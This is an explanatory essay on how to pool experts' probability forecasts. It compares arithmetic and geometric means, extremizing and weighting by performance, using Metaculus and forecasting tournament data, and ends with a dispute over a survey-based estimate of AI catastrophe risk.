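### Experts with separate evidence

In the simulation, the right answer always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. It can fall outside that range when experts have separate evidence. Mennen describes two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both end up at 25%. Each expert's odds have gone from 1 to 1/3, so each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Combining their evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 against, or a probability of 10%, which is below both forecasts.

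Now suppose they started at 10%. Their odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/3, so each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the odds from 1/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Both means give 25% in both cases, and so does every other rule that respects unanimity. In the last section unanimity seemed too obvious to argue about, but here it gives the wrong answer. The missing ingredient is the prior, the probability that the experts shared before they saw their separate evidence. With a prior, the correct rule is to add up the changes:

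pooled log odds = prior log odds + the sum of each expert's change from the prior

With a prior of 50%, this amounts to multiplying the experts' odds, the method that Dietrich and List favour for private information.

This rule requires the experts' evidence to be independent once we know whether the event happens, and seeing different things doesn't guarantee that. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, two experts forecast tomorrow's flip of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each sees a different flip today, and both flips land heads, so both experts say 2/3. Adding up their evidence would give 4/5, as it did for the two-headed coin, but the right answer is 3/4. Both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias, so the second partly repeats the first.

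One of Mennen's commenters gave a more extreme case. Two people assume that half the balls in an urn are black. Each then draws a large sample and finds that about a quarter are. Both give the next ball a 25% chance of being black, which is the right pooled forecast whatever they assumed at first. Mennen replied that the samples aren't independent evidence, since each person could have predicted that the other would find about the same proportion. That is correct, but it means that when two experts start at 50% and both report 25%, the right pooled forecast can be 10% or 25%, even if they have no observations in common.

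### Evidence that works only in combination

A card game from the forum debate shows that even a known prior may not be enough to determine the right average. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately reports that C has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it, and the right pooled forecast is 100%.

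Both means give C a 50% chance of winning. Adding up the evidence does a little better. C's chance was 1/3 before anyone looked, which is odds of 1/2, and each report doubles the odds, giving odds of 2, or 67%. That is still too low, because A's and B's reports are much more informative together than separately.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a worse case. Two experts each learn the result of a separate coin flip, and the event happens if the results differ. Together they know whether it happens, but each says 50% whatever they see, so no formula for combining their forecasts can recover the answer.

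One reply in the forum debate was that this kind of dependence is unusual, which seems fair, because a second expert on the same subject usually adds less than the first. Economists call such pieces of information substitutes, and call them complements when the second adds more than the first. The cards in the card game are complements. Learning A's card reduces the expected Brier score of the best forecast from 0.22 to 0.17, and learning B's card as well reduces it to zero, a reduction three times as large as the first.

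### Extremizing

Most panels probably fall somewhere between identical and independent evidence, where averaging does too little and adding does too much. Extremizing is a compromise. It raises the odds of a pooled probability p to a power a greater than 1, which turns p into

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 2/3 becomes 4/5, which is correct if the forecasters saw different flips of the coin from the basket. With a = 1, the forecast stays at 2/3, which is correct if they saw the same flip.

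*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two effects that leave an average too close to 50%. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an error can raise it by less than one percentage point but lower it by many, so errors that are equally likely in both directions still pull the arithmetic mean down. For example, suppose the best forecast is 90% and two people miss it by 2 in log odds, one in each direction. Their forecasts are 98.5% and 54.9%. The arithmetic mean of these is 76.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 90%.

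This supports averaging log odds as much as it supports extremizing. A commenter on Mennen's post claimed that errors of this kind make averaging log odds exactly right. Mennen replied that the claim fails even with one forecaster, because a single noisy forecast of 98.5% is probably too extreme and the geometric mean of one number is just that number. The commenter withdrew the claim, but added that with many forecasters the average log odds would still approach the right answer, while the average probability would not.

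The other effect is that forecasters move their estimates toward 50% because they know they are missing information. Someone whose evidence points strongly one way may still say only 60%, because there could be contrary evidence they haven't seen. This is sensible, and each forecaster may be perfectly calibrated. But if many people say 60% for different reasons, anyone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. This shift affects the median and the geometric mean of odds as well as the arithmetic mean. In the model that Baron and colleagues use, it multiplies every forecaster's log odds by some fraction c, so raising the odds to the power 1/c reverses it.

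Satopää and several co-authors also published a statistical model in 2014 that combines the two effects. In it, each forecaster's log odds equal the right log odds divided by a, plus random noise. Averaging the log odds reduces the noise and multiplying by a undoes the shading, so the best estimate is the geometric mean of odds raised to the power a. The model's weakness is that a is just a number to fit to past questions. Satopää and colleagues later criticized models of this type for treating forecasters as if they all applied the same method to the same data and made small mistakes.

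Their replacement includes the overlap explicitly. It treats the evidence as a large pool of tiny pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool, and both give the event a 70% chance. If they saw the same pieces, the right pooled forecast is 70%. If they shared half of the pieces they saw, it is 77.5%, and if they shared none, it is about 92%.

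The two accounts differ on whether experts' forecasts need more or less extremizing. Baron and colleagues expect them to need less, because experts are missing less information. Their data from a forecasting tournament fit this. The best power for the median was 1.78 among people who rated themselves as more expert and 2.34 among the rest. Satopää and colleagues expect experts' forecasts to need more, because a well-informed group has more information to combine. Both may be right, depending on whether the experts all have the same extra knowledge.

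### Which way to push, and how far

The standard extremizing formula pushes a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts started there. In Mennen's example, two experts each report 25%. If their prior was 50%, raising the pooled odds of 1/3 to the power 2 correctly gives 10%. If their prior was 10%, the reports are evidence for the event and the pooled forecast should rise to 50%, but the same formula would still give 10%.

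Neyman and Roughgarden therefore push the average away from the prior:

pooled forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

In their example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The forecasts average 1.33%. For three forecasters, d is 1.415, which lowers the estimate to 0.64%.

They choose d for the worst case, in which an adversary picks what each expert knows to make the pooled forecast do as badly as possible. The benchmark is someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The table shows how much of that person's improvement over the prior, measured by squared error, each method is guaranteed to achieve.

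| Number of experts | One expert at random | Simple average | Average pushed away from the prior | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

As the number of experts grows, the factor d approaches √3, or about 1.73. Forecasts from experts with fully independent evidence could need a factor as large as the number of experts, and forecasts from experts with identical evidence need a factor of 1, so 1.73 is a compromise between the two.

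The guarantee assumes that the person pooling knows the prior and that the experts' information satisfies a strong version of the substitutes condition, which excludes cases like the card game. Roughly, making one more expert's evidence public must not make it harder for any group of experts to predict what another group believes. The proof is about averages of ordinary quantities, such as growth rates, so using 1.73 as a power for odds is an extrapolation. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no other method has a better guarantee, but only for the case of two experts.

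Extremizing is meant to make up for evidence that averaging dilutes, so the case for it is weaker when experts share information. If they all have the same evidence, averaging dilutes none of it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Publishing forecasts has a similar effect to teamwork, because an expert who has seen the others' numbers has probably moved towards them already, and extremizing a lot would count the same evidence again. The factor of 1.73 is meant for cases where it isn't known how much evidence the experts share, so there is no reason to use it for a panel known to share most of its evidence.

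### A working rule, tried on AI timelines

The main advocate of the geometric mean in the forum debate later proposed, as a working rule, using the arithmetic mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, a forecaster might make one estimate of when transformative AI will arrive if it grows out of systems like today's language models, and another if it comes from computer emulations of brains. The forecaster would then take the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each route is. For experts' all-things-considered views, the rule is to use the geometric mean of odds, and to extremize the result only if the same group's past forecasts have been underconfident.

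The first part of the rule is the mixture argument. The second part has weaker support. It suits experts who have taken in different amounts of the same evidence, or who make random errors in log odds, but it does too little when experts have separate evidence. One commenter doubted that the two parts can be sharply separated, since assumptions can be more or less exclusive and a person's judgment is also a kind of model.

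Forecasts of advanced AI are a hard case for the rule, because researchers read many of the same papers but interpret them through different models. Suppose three researchers estimate the chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2040. The first thinks larger versions of present systems will be enough, and says 90%. The second thinks a few more breakthroughs are necessary, and says 30%. The third thinks it will take a completely different approach, and says 2%. The arithmetic mean is 40.7%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 30%.

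If each number is what the researcher's own model implies, and only one model can be right, the mixture argument applies and the right average is the arithmetic mean, 40.7%. If each researcher instead allows for being wrong by giving their own model an 80% chance and the other two 10% each, their forecasts become about 75%, 33% and 14%. The arithmetic mean is still 40.7%, but the geometric mean rises to 38.2%. Most of the original gap between the two means came from researchers treating their own model as certain.

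These researchers disagree about which model to trust, whereas the experts in the simulation disagree because some have read further than others. For disagreement about models, the case for the arithmetic mean is stronger, at least if nobody can say which researcher's judgment of the models is best. The working rule recommends the geometric mean for published forecasts and survey answers because they are taken to be all-things-considered views, but that seems too hasty here. There is also little case for extremizing the average, because the papers are available to all the researchers and it is unclear what prior to push away from.

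An interviewer could avoid some of this guesswork by asking each researcher how likely each model is to be right, and what they would forecast if it were. The three researchers above would agree on the forecast under each model and disagree only about how likely each model is to be right. Averaging their probabilities for the models gives each model a one-third chance of being right, and the event a 40.7% chance of happening.

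## Which average has been more accurate?

In most tests that pooled old forecasts and compared the results with what happened, the geometric mean of odds has scored somewhat better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. But much of its lead seems to come from crowds being underconfident, which extremizing can correct with either mean.

### Trivia and geopolitics

David Seaver ran an early test in 1978, with 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions. The two means scored about the same. But the individual forecasts lay between 5% and 95%, where the two means are usually close, so the test was unlikely to show much difference.

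In 2014, Satopää and several co-authors published a larger test alongside their statistical model, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized geometric mean had the best score.

The questions came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used four years of its data to study why some methods do better than others. Instead of log odds, they averaged probits, a very similar scale based on the normal curve. For untrained people working alone and forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Cancelling out random errors improved it by 0.07, but 0.02 of that was lost, mainly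 because the average drifted towards 50%, as Baron and colleagues had predicted. Averaging probits avoided nearly all of this drift.

The choice of average mattered much less for the tournament's "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants each year, who then worked together in teams. The differences between methods were small and not statistically significant. This makes sense because skilled people who share information tend to give similar forecasts.

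Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 methods on three datasets. In one, participants estimated the chance that each of 25 social science claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The other two had 155 and 304 events from the tournament. The methods had similar Brier scores, ranging from 0.11 to 0.15 on the first dataset, 0.09 to 0.10 on the second and 0.06 to 0.08 on the third.

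An extremized arithmetic mean stood out. The plain arithmetic mean and the median were among the worst, and the average of log odds was mostly in the middle on the one dataset where all 21 methods could be compared. However, Hanea and colleagues chose the strength of the extremizing to suit each dataset. On the replication claims, their formula turned an average of 60% into 77% and 70% into 94%. This drastic correction worked because the plain average was on the right side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. It would have made the forecasts much less accurate for a group that was often on the wrong side.

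### The Metaculus test

A commenter in the forum debate ran a test with more questions, using 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A typical question had about 78 forecasters. The commenter pooled the forecasts in several ways and scored each method twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Method | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more |
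|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the median, and the median beat the arithmetic mean, on both scores and with both sets of weights.

The geometric mean of the raw probabilities did slightly better still, with an equal-weights Brier score of 0.128, even though this method gives inconsistent answers when a question is reversed. The commenter attributed this to Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that events would happen, since the method gives lower figures than the geometric mean of odds. When the main advocate of the geometric mean reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no", the raw version did clearly worse. It had scored well only because its error happened to offset the crowd's.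 In a later rerun on the original questions, it no longer came out ahead.

The test also can't show how the geometric mean performs when a forecaster is almost certain, which is when the two means differ most. The commenter's program sorted forecasts into whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so a forecast of one in a thousand counted as 1%. The test by Satopää and colleagues has the same limitation, because they changed forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

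### Is it the average, or the crowd's underconfidence?

The raw geometric mean's success shows that any method can win if it errs in the opposite direction to the crowd. Mennen made this objection to the geometric mean of odds. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities. If the pooled forecasts in a dataset are too close to 50%, any method that moves them away from 50% will improve the scores, whether or not it is a better way to combine opinions. Mennen expected the geometric mean's advantage to disappear if both means were extremized by the best amount.

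In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla, the geometric mean's main advocate in the forum debate, used 899 Metaculus questions to find the power that gave each mean its best log score. With equal weights, the best power was 1.5 for the geometric mean and 1.6 for the arithmetic mean.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, not extremized | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
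| Brier score, extremized | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.001 |
| Log score, not extremized | 0.439 | 0.410 | 0.029 |
| Log score, extremized | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

These figures support Mennen more than Sevilla, because extremizing both means removes about seven-eighths of the gap in Brier scores and nearly three-quarters of the gap in log scores. The geometric mean still has the better log score after extremizing, as Sevilla had argued in the forum debate. But the comparison used the same questions to choose the powers and to score the results, a weakness Sevilla acknowledged, so a difference of 0.001 is too small to mean much.

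Researchers had already run a test that avoids this problem, using tournament data from 1,401 forecasters on 176 questions. They fitted a correction on 90% of the questions, scored it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this until they had scored every question. This procedure, called cross-validation, prevents a method from scoring well merely by fitting the answers it is tested on. Their correction could stretch the log odds, as extremizing does, and also shift them all up or down.

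The plain arithmetic mean had a Brier score of about 0.153. Correcting it lowered the score to 0.120, and averaging corrected log odds instead lowered it to 0.112. The correction therefore lowered the score about four times as much as switching to log odds did. The additional gain from log odds may have been partly luck, because the corrected arithmetic mean improved on the plain one by 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 35%, and the 27% improvement of corrected log odds over the plain mean is well inside that range.

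The correction mostly lowered the forecasts. In the log odds version, it roughly halved each forecaster's odds and then stretched the log odds by only about 16%. These forecasters mainly erred by expecting too many events to happen, and simple extremizing would not have fixed that for events they put above 50%.

Metaculus users became better calibrated over time, which allows another check of Mennen's objection. On the most recent 330 questions at the time of the debate, with extra weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.090 and the arithmetic mean 0.094. The gap had narrowed from 0.006 to 0.004, while the gap in log scores stayed at about 0.02. This is some evidence that the geometric mean has an advantage of its own. But the forecast that had become well calibrated was the site's published median. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts tends to be closer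 to 50%, so it may still have been underconfident.

The geometric mean probably has a small advantage on questions like these, even after allowing for underconfidence. But someone who already has a good correction for a crowd's underconfidence would lose little by using the arithmetic mean.

### Can anyone choose the extremizing factor in advance?

The Metaculus commenter also tried raising the geometric mean's odds to the power 2.5. The Brier score hardly changed, from 0.130 to 0.131, but the log score worsened from 0.409 to 0.430. A power of 2.5 turns a pooled forecast of 90% into 99.6%. If the event does not happen, the log score is 5.5 instead of 2.3, and a few misses like that can cancel out the gains on many other questions.

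Neyman suggested a smaller power. Sevilla tried 1.5, which turns 90% into 96.4%, and the extremized geometric mean scored best. Sevilla wrote that this result had restored some faith in extremizing.

The commenter was not convinced, because by Metaculus's own measure its forecasts had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% since. A power fitted to the whole history would therefore correct for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. The commenter also pointed out that unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some power would always have improved its past scores. That power won't necessarily improve the next hundred forecasts.

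Sevilla then proposed choosing the power that would have worked best on the last 100 questions and using it for the next 100. Sevilla gave this rule about a 70% chance of beating the plain geometric mean. The commenter tested it on past data and found that, over the last 200 or so questions, its lead was so small that the two methods were hard to tell apart. The commenter offered to bet against the rule at Sevilla's odds.

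*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* provides better evidence for extremizing, because it tests a power that nobody fitted to the data. Sevilla used Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case factor, about 1.73 for a large crowd, as the power. With equal weights, this gave a Brier score of 0.126 and a log score of 0.393, almost the same as the fitted power of 1.5. The scores improved to 0.120 and 0.377 when Sevilla pushed forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", instead of from 50%. Sevilla admits that this is a kind of cheating, since forecasters could not have known the 36% figure in advance, though the share seems to have been fairly stable over time. Neyman, who read a draft, thought that people should choose the factor from data, with theory only as a guide.

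The tournament data also show that extremizing can reduce accuracy. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much of a crowd's disagreement is random error and how much comes from different information, and usually extremizes the average accordingly. It was the most accurate of their formulas that need no past results. But when nearly all the forecasters came from the same team, it did worse than simply averaging their probits. The method treated some of the team's disagreement as a sign of separate evidence, when most of it was probably error.

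In one year of the tournament, some participants traded on prediction markets instead of giving forecasts directly. The market price was more accurate than any of these formulas. Unlike a formula, traders can judge how much of the evidence others have already taken into account.

### Weights mattered more than the choice of mean

On Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean did. With equal weights, switching improved the score by 0.008, to 0.130. Recency weighting improved the arithmetic mean's score by 0.016, to 0.122, and the geometric mean's by 0.014.

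Weighting forecasters by skill seemed to improve accuracy further. Metaculus's own formula, which gave more weight to users with better records, had the best scores, 0.110 and 0.359. But those scores cover only 722 of the questions, and the commenter later noted that the formula had been doing worse on recent questions.

Recency weights work because many Metaculus forecasts are out of date. A forecast made in January and never updated does not reflect any later news. In a survey where everyone answers in the same month, no forecasts are stale, so recency weights cannot produce this large gain.

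The tournament results are less favourable to weighting. Satopää and colleagues used cross-validation to test combinations of three adjustments: using only the most recent forecasts, weighting people by their past accuracy and how often they updated, and correcting the average with a fitted shift and stretch. Both kinds of weighting helped, but the fitted correction on its own did about as well as any combination that included weights, so weights don't always matter more than other adjustments.

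When there are no past scores, a pollster might look for other signs of skill. Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people by their quiz scores, the length of their comments, the number of reasons they gave, and how narrow a range they put around their best estimate. Narrow ranges were the most promising sign, as four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on the replication claims used the width of the range. But with only 25 claims, the differences could easily be due to chance, and they doubted that the results justified the extra work for participants. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which weights set by a statistical model produced a more accurate forecast than simply giving more weight to confident forecasters.

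### Cooke's classical model

The longest record of weighting experts by performance comes from Roger Cooke's "classical model", which governments and companies have used for questions on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning. Experts answer two sets of questions about quantities in their field. For one set, the calibration questions, the analyst knows the true values or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

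The analyst then scores each expert on two things. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true values fit the expert's ranges. About one in ten true values should fall outside the ranges, and about half should be above the expert's median. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, so an expert gets little weight for giving wide, safe ranges or narrow, wrong ones.

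In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the pooled forecasts on the other 20%. For a study with ten such questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight used to set the weights.

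Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in five million. The combined score was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where a single expert got all the weight and 1.4 in the others, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding one very good expert.

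The test measured this success with the same kind of score that set the weights. Performance weights did slightly worse on statistical accuracy, with an average of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they won because their ranges were much narrower. Whether narrower ranges justify the lower statistical accuracy depends on what the forecast is for, and a builder of sea walls might well prefer the wider ranges.

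Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or were just lucky. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel many times and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. Performance varied far more within the real panels than shuffling could produce.

How people combine the ranges also affects accuracy. One study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions, weighted equally, was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from combining distributions first.

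All of this concerns quantities, and doing the same for probabilities of events is harder. Hanea and colleagues note that measuring someone's skill reliably takes many more calibration questions when the answers are only yes or no. An expert who gives ten events a 70% chance and sees five of them happen may be overconfident or just unlucky.

### What short questions can show about distant ones

The tournament questions in the 2022 analysis were open for at most 180 days, and most of the comparisons used forecasts made within 60 days of the answer. Forecasts about advanced AI are often about events 20 years or more away.

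Even within those 60 days, the results depended on how much time remained. Close to the deadline, some forecasters had seen news that others had missed, and methods that combine separate information did well. Further out, there was less news to miss, and most of the improvement came from reducing random error and bias. Fitted corrections also began to add their own errors at longer horizons. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people are roughly equally ignorant about the distant future. For long-range questions, they suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits, which would be close to taking the geometric mean of odds without extremizing.

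This advice is sensible, but it extrapolates from two months to several decades, and there is no obvious base rate for machines that can do every job. No crowd has had large numbers of its 20-year AI forecasts resolve, so nobody can fit an extremizing factor or find out who deserves more weight. Many questions about AI would also help less than many tournament questions, because one surprise about the speed of progress could decide most of them at once.

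The geometric mean's good record comes mainly from crowds whose average forecasts were too close to 50% or too high. If AI researchers' long-range forecasts are instead too far from 50% or too low, the arithmetic mean could be more accurate. For the three researchers in the last section, the arithmetic mean was 40.7% and the geometric mean of odds was 30%. Over many cases with these forecasts, the geometric mean would get the better Brier score only if the event happened less than about 35% of the time. We can't infer that rate from results on hundreds of questions about elections and ceasefires.

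## How much should one extreme probability count?

The arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds differ most when one forecaster is nearly certain. We can learn little about this case from past scores, because the Metaculus test counted every forecast below 1% as 1%.

Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and a second gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.04%. The table shows how the two means change if the first expert stays at 10% while the second becomes more certain that the event won't happen.

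| Second expert's forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| One in a million | 5.00005% | 0.033% |
| One in a billion | just over 5% | 0.001% |
| Zero | 5% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean can't fall below 5%, which is half of the first expert's forecast. The geometric mean can get arbitrarily close to zero, because the pooled odds fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, every time the second expert's odds fall by a factor of 10.

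A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if 999 other people said 90%. Its odds are zero, so the product of everyone's odds is zero too. A single forecast of 100% instead pushes the pooled forecast to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the geometric mean is undefined.

A veto is sometimes right. In the earlier coin example, you had seen the first toss land heads, so any sequence starting with tails was impossible. But most forecasters don't have such conclusive evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts with a probability of zero must keep it whatever evidence arrives, and few people who write "0%" on a form mean that.

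Zeros are fairly common. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. On four questions about human extinction, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters, so the geometric mean would have been zero on all four. An analyst who later pooled the forecasts left the zeros out. But then an answer of "one in a trillion" lowers the result a lot, while an answer of "zero" doesn't affect it.

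Sevilla pointed out that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one forecaster in ten says 90%, the mean is at least 9%, even if the other nine are sure the event won't happen.

### An insider, a gamble and a lottery

Sevilla's main example is an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider who has private information that the event is very unlikely. Whether the insider says 0.1% or 0.01% should matter, since a forecast of 0.01% implies much stronger evidence. The geometric mean drops from 1.04% to 0.33%, but the arithmetic mean barely changes.

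Mennen thought this example was unfair, because anyone who knows which expert is the insider should give that expert more weight. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the arithmetic mean falls to 1.09%, close to the geometric mean. But the insider's exact number still hardly affects the arithmetic mean, which would be 1.01% if the insider said 0.01%. This small effect is reasonable if there is a 10% chance that the outsider is right, but not if the insider's evidence is as good as Sevilla supposes.

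The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in favour of the arithmetic mean. You can have 10 for certain, or a gamble that pays 500 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Two experts put the probability of the event at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you use the arithmetic mean, so you should take it, but only about 5 if you use the geometric mean.

If the second expert's forecast drops to one in a billion and the prize rises to 500,000, the geometric mean still values the gamble at about 5, which implies that you should refuse it. Ord found this crazy, since one of the two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning the 500,000.

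Another commenter imagined asking three equally trusted sources how likely an organisation is to close within ten years for a particular reason. They say 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 3.4% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. A manager who saw only the geometric mean might not investigate, even though one source thinks the chance is one in ten.

A lottery provides a counterexample. Nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make a ticket for a $50 million jackpot worth about $500,000. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million, which is still too high but much more sensible.

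The lottery example is convincing because we know how lotteries work, so we can tell that the tenth person is mistaken. In Ord's gamble, we don't know which expert is mistaken. If exactly one of them is right, as in the mixture argument, the original gamble is worth taking when the expert who said 10% has more than about a 20% chance of being right. With a prize of 500,000, a chance of about one in 5,000 is enough. So the disagreement is about how likely the less extreme forecaster is to be right, and we can't find that by taking either mean of the forecasts.

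### Average the quantity the decision depends on

Ord also described a case in which the arithmetic mean of probabilities does badly. Two experts estimate an institution's annual chance of failure, again at 10% and 0.1%, and someone wants to know how long the institution will last. If that chance is a constant p, the expected lifetime is 1/p years.

- The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, gives 19.8 years.
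- The geometric mean of odds, 1.04%, gives about 96 years, which Ord rounded to 100.
- Calculating a lifetime from each expert's forecast gives 10 years and 1,000 years, which average to 505.

Ord preferred 505 years, which is the correct expected lifetime if each expert is equally likely to be right. It corresponds to a constant annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two forecasts.

The chance that the institution fails in the first year is still 5.05%. This is consistent with an expected lifetime of 505 years because the risk falls over time. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert, so the pooled annual risk falls to about 2.7% after ten years and about 0.15% after fifty. The figure of 19.8 years is wrong because it leaves out this evidence.

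A commenter generalized this. Suppose the value of an option depends on the probability through some function f, and each expert is equally likely to be right. The single probability p that leads to the correct decision satisfies

f(p) = (f(p₁) + f(p₂)) / 2

For Ord's gamble, f is proportional to p, so the arithmetic mean is the right average. For a lifetime, f is 1/p, so the harmonic mean is right. The geometric mean of odds would be right if the option's value rose in proportion to the log odds, but few practical decisions work that way.

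Sevilla objected that people should pool the forecasts first and then calculate whatever they need, because a good pooled forecast shouldn't depend on its use. Ord's example doesn't really contradict this. Someone who keeps both possible annual risks, with a 50% chance of each, can calculate both the 5.05% and the 505 years from the same pooled forecast. They can't do this if they reduce it to one annual risk. It is safer to work out what each forecast implies for the decision and average those results, at least when the experts' numbers come from competing models.

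The extreme numbers can also come from one person. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who would bet on an event at a low enough price, against it at a high enough price, and not at all in between. Mennen explains the refusal by noting that a person offering a bet may know something. Suppose you would bet on the event at prices below 2% and against it at prices above 50%. If the other bettor's information is equally likely to justify either figure, your current probability should be 26%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds would give 12.5%.

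### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Alex Bates wrote for a contest held by the Future Fund, estimates the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had put this risk at 15% and said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its priorities.

Bates used six steps from a report by Joe Carlsmith, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. One step is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Bates asked people in online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier steps had happened, and 42 replied. The pooled answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

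Bates thought this figure was misleading because it ignored how much people disagreed about each step. The essay therefore borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no signs of aliens. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. A single low answer greatly reduces the product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

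Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure, while the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. So the choice of average determined whether the estimate was below the Future Fund's 3% threshold.

Critics argued that only the arithmetic mean made sense here. Bates had described the results as possible worlds with different levels of risk. If we don't know which world we live in, the overall risk is the average of the risks in each world, weighted by how probable each world is. One commenter noted that 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. These alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

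Another critic gave the example of a game you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the right figure for a bet is the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so you would refuse a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, even though it is worth $5 on average.

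These objections seem to rule out 1.6% as a probability to bet on. Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of results, because policies suited to a high-risk world may not suit a low-risk one. That is a fair point if the spread reflects facts about the world that research could uncover, but this spread came from disagreement among respondents. The same overall risk can also be divided up in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, and we can't tell from the survey which description is useful.

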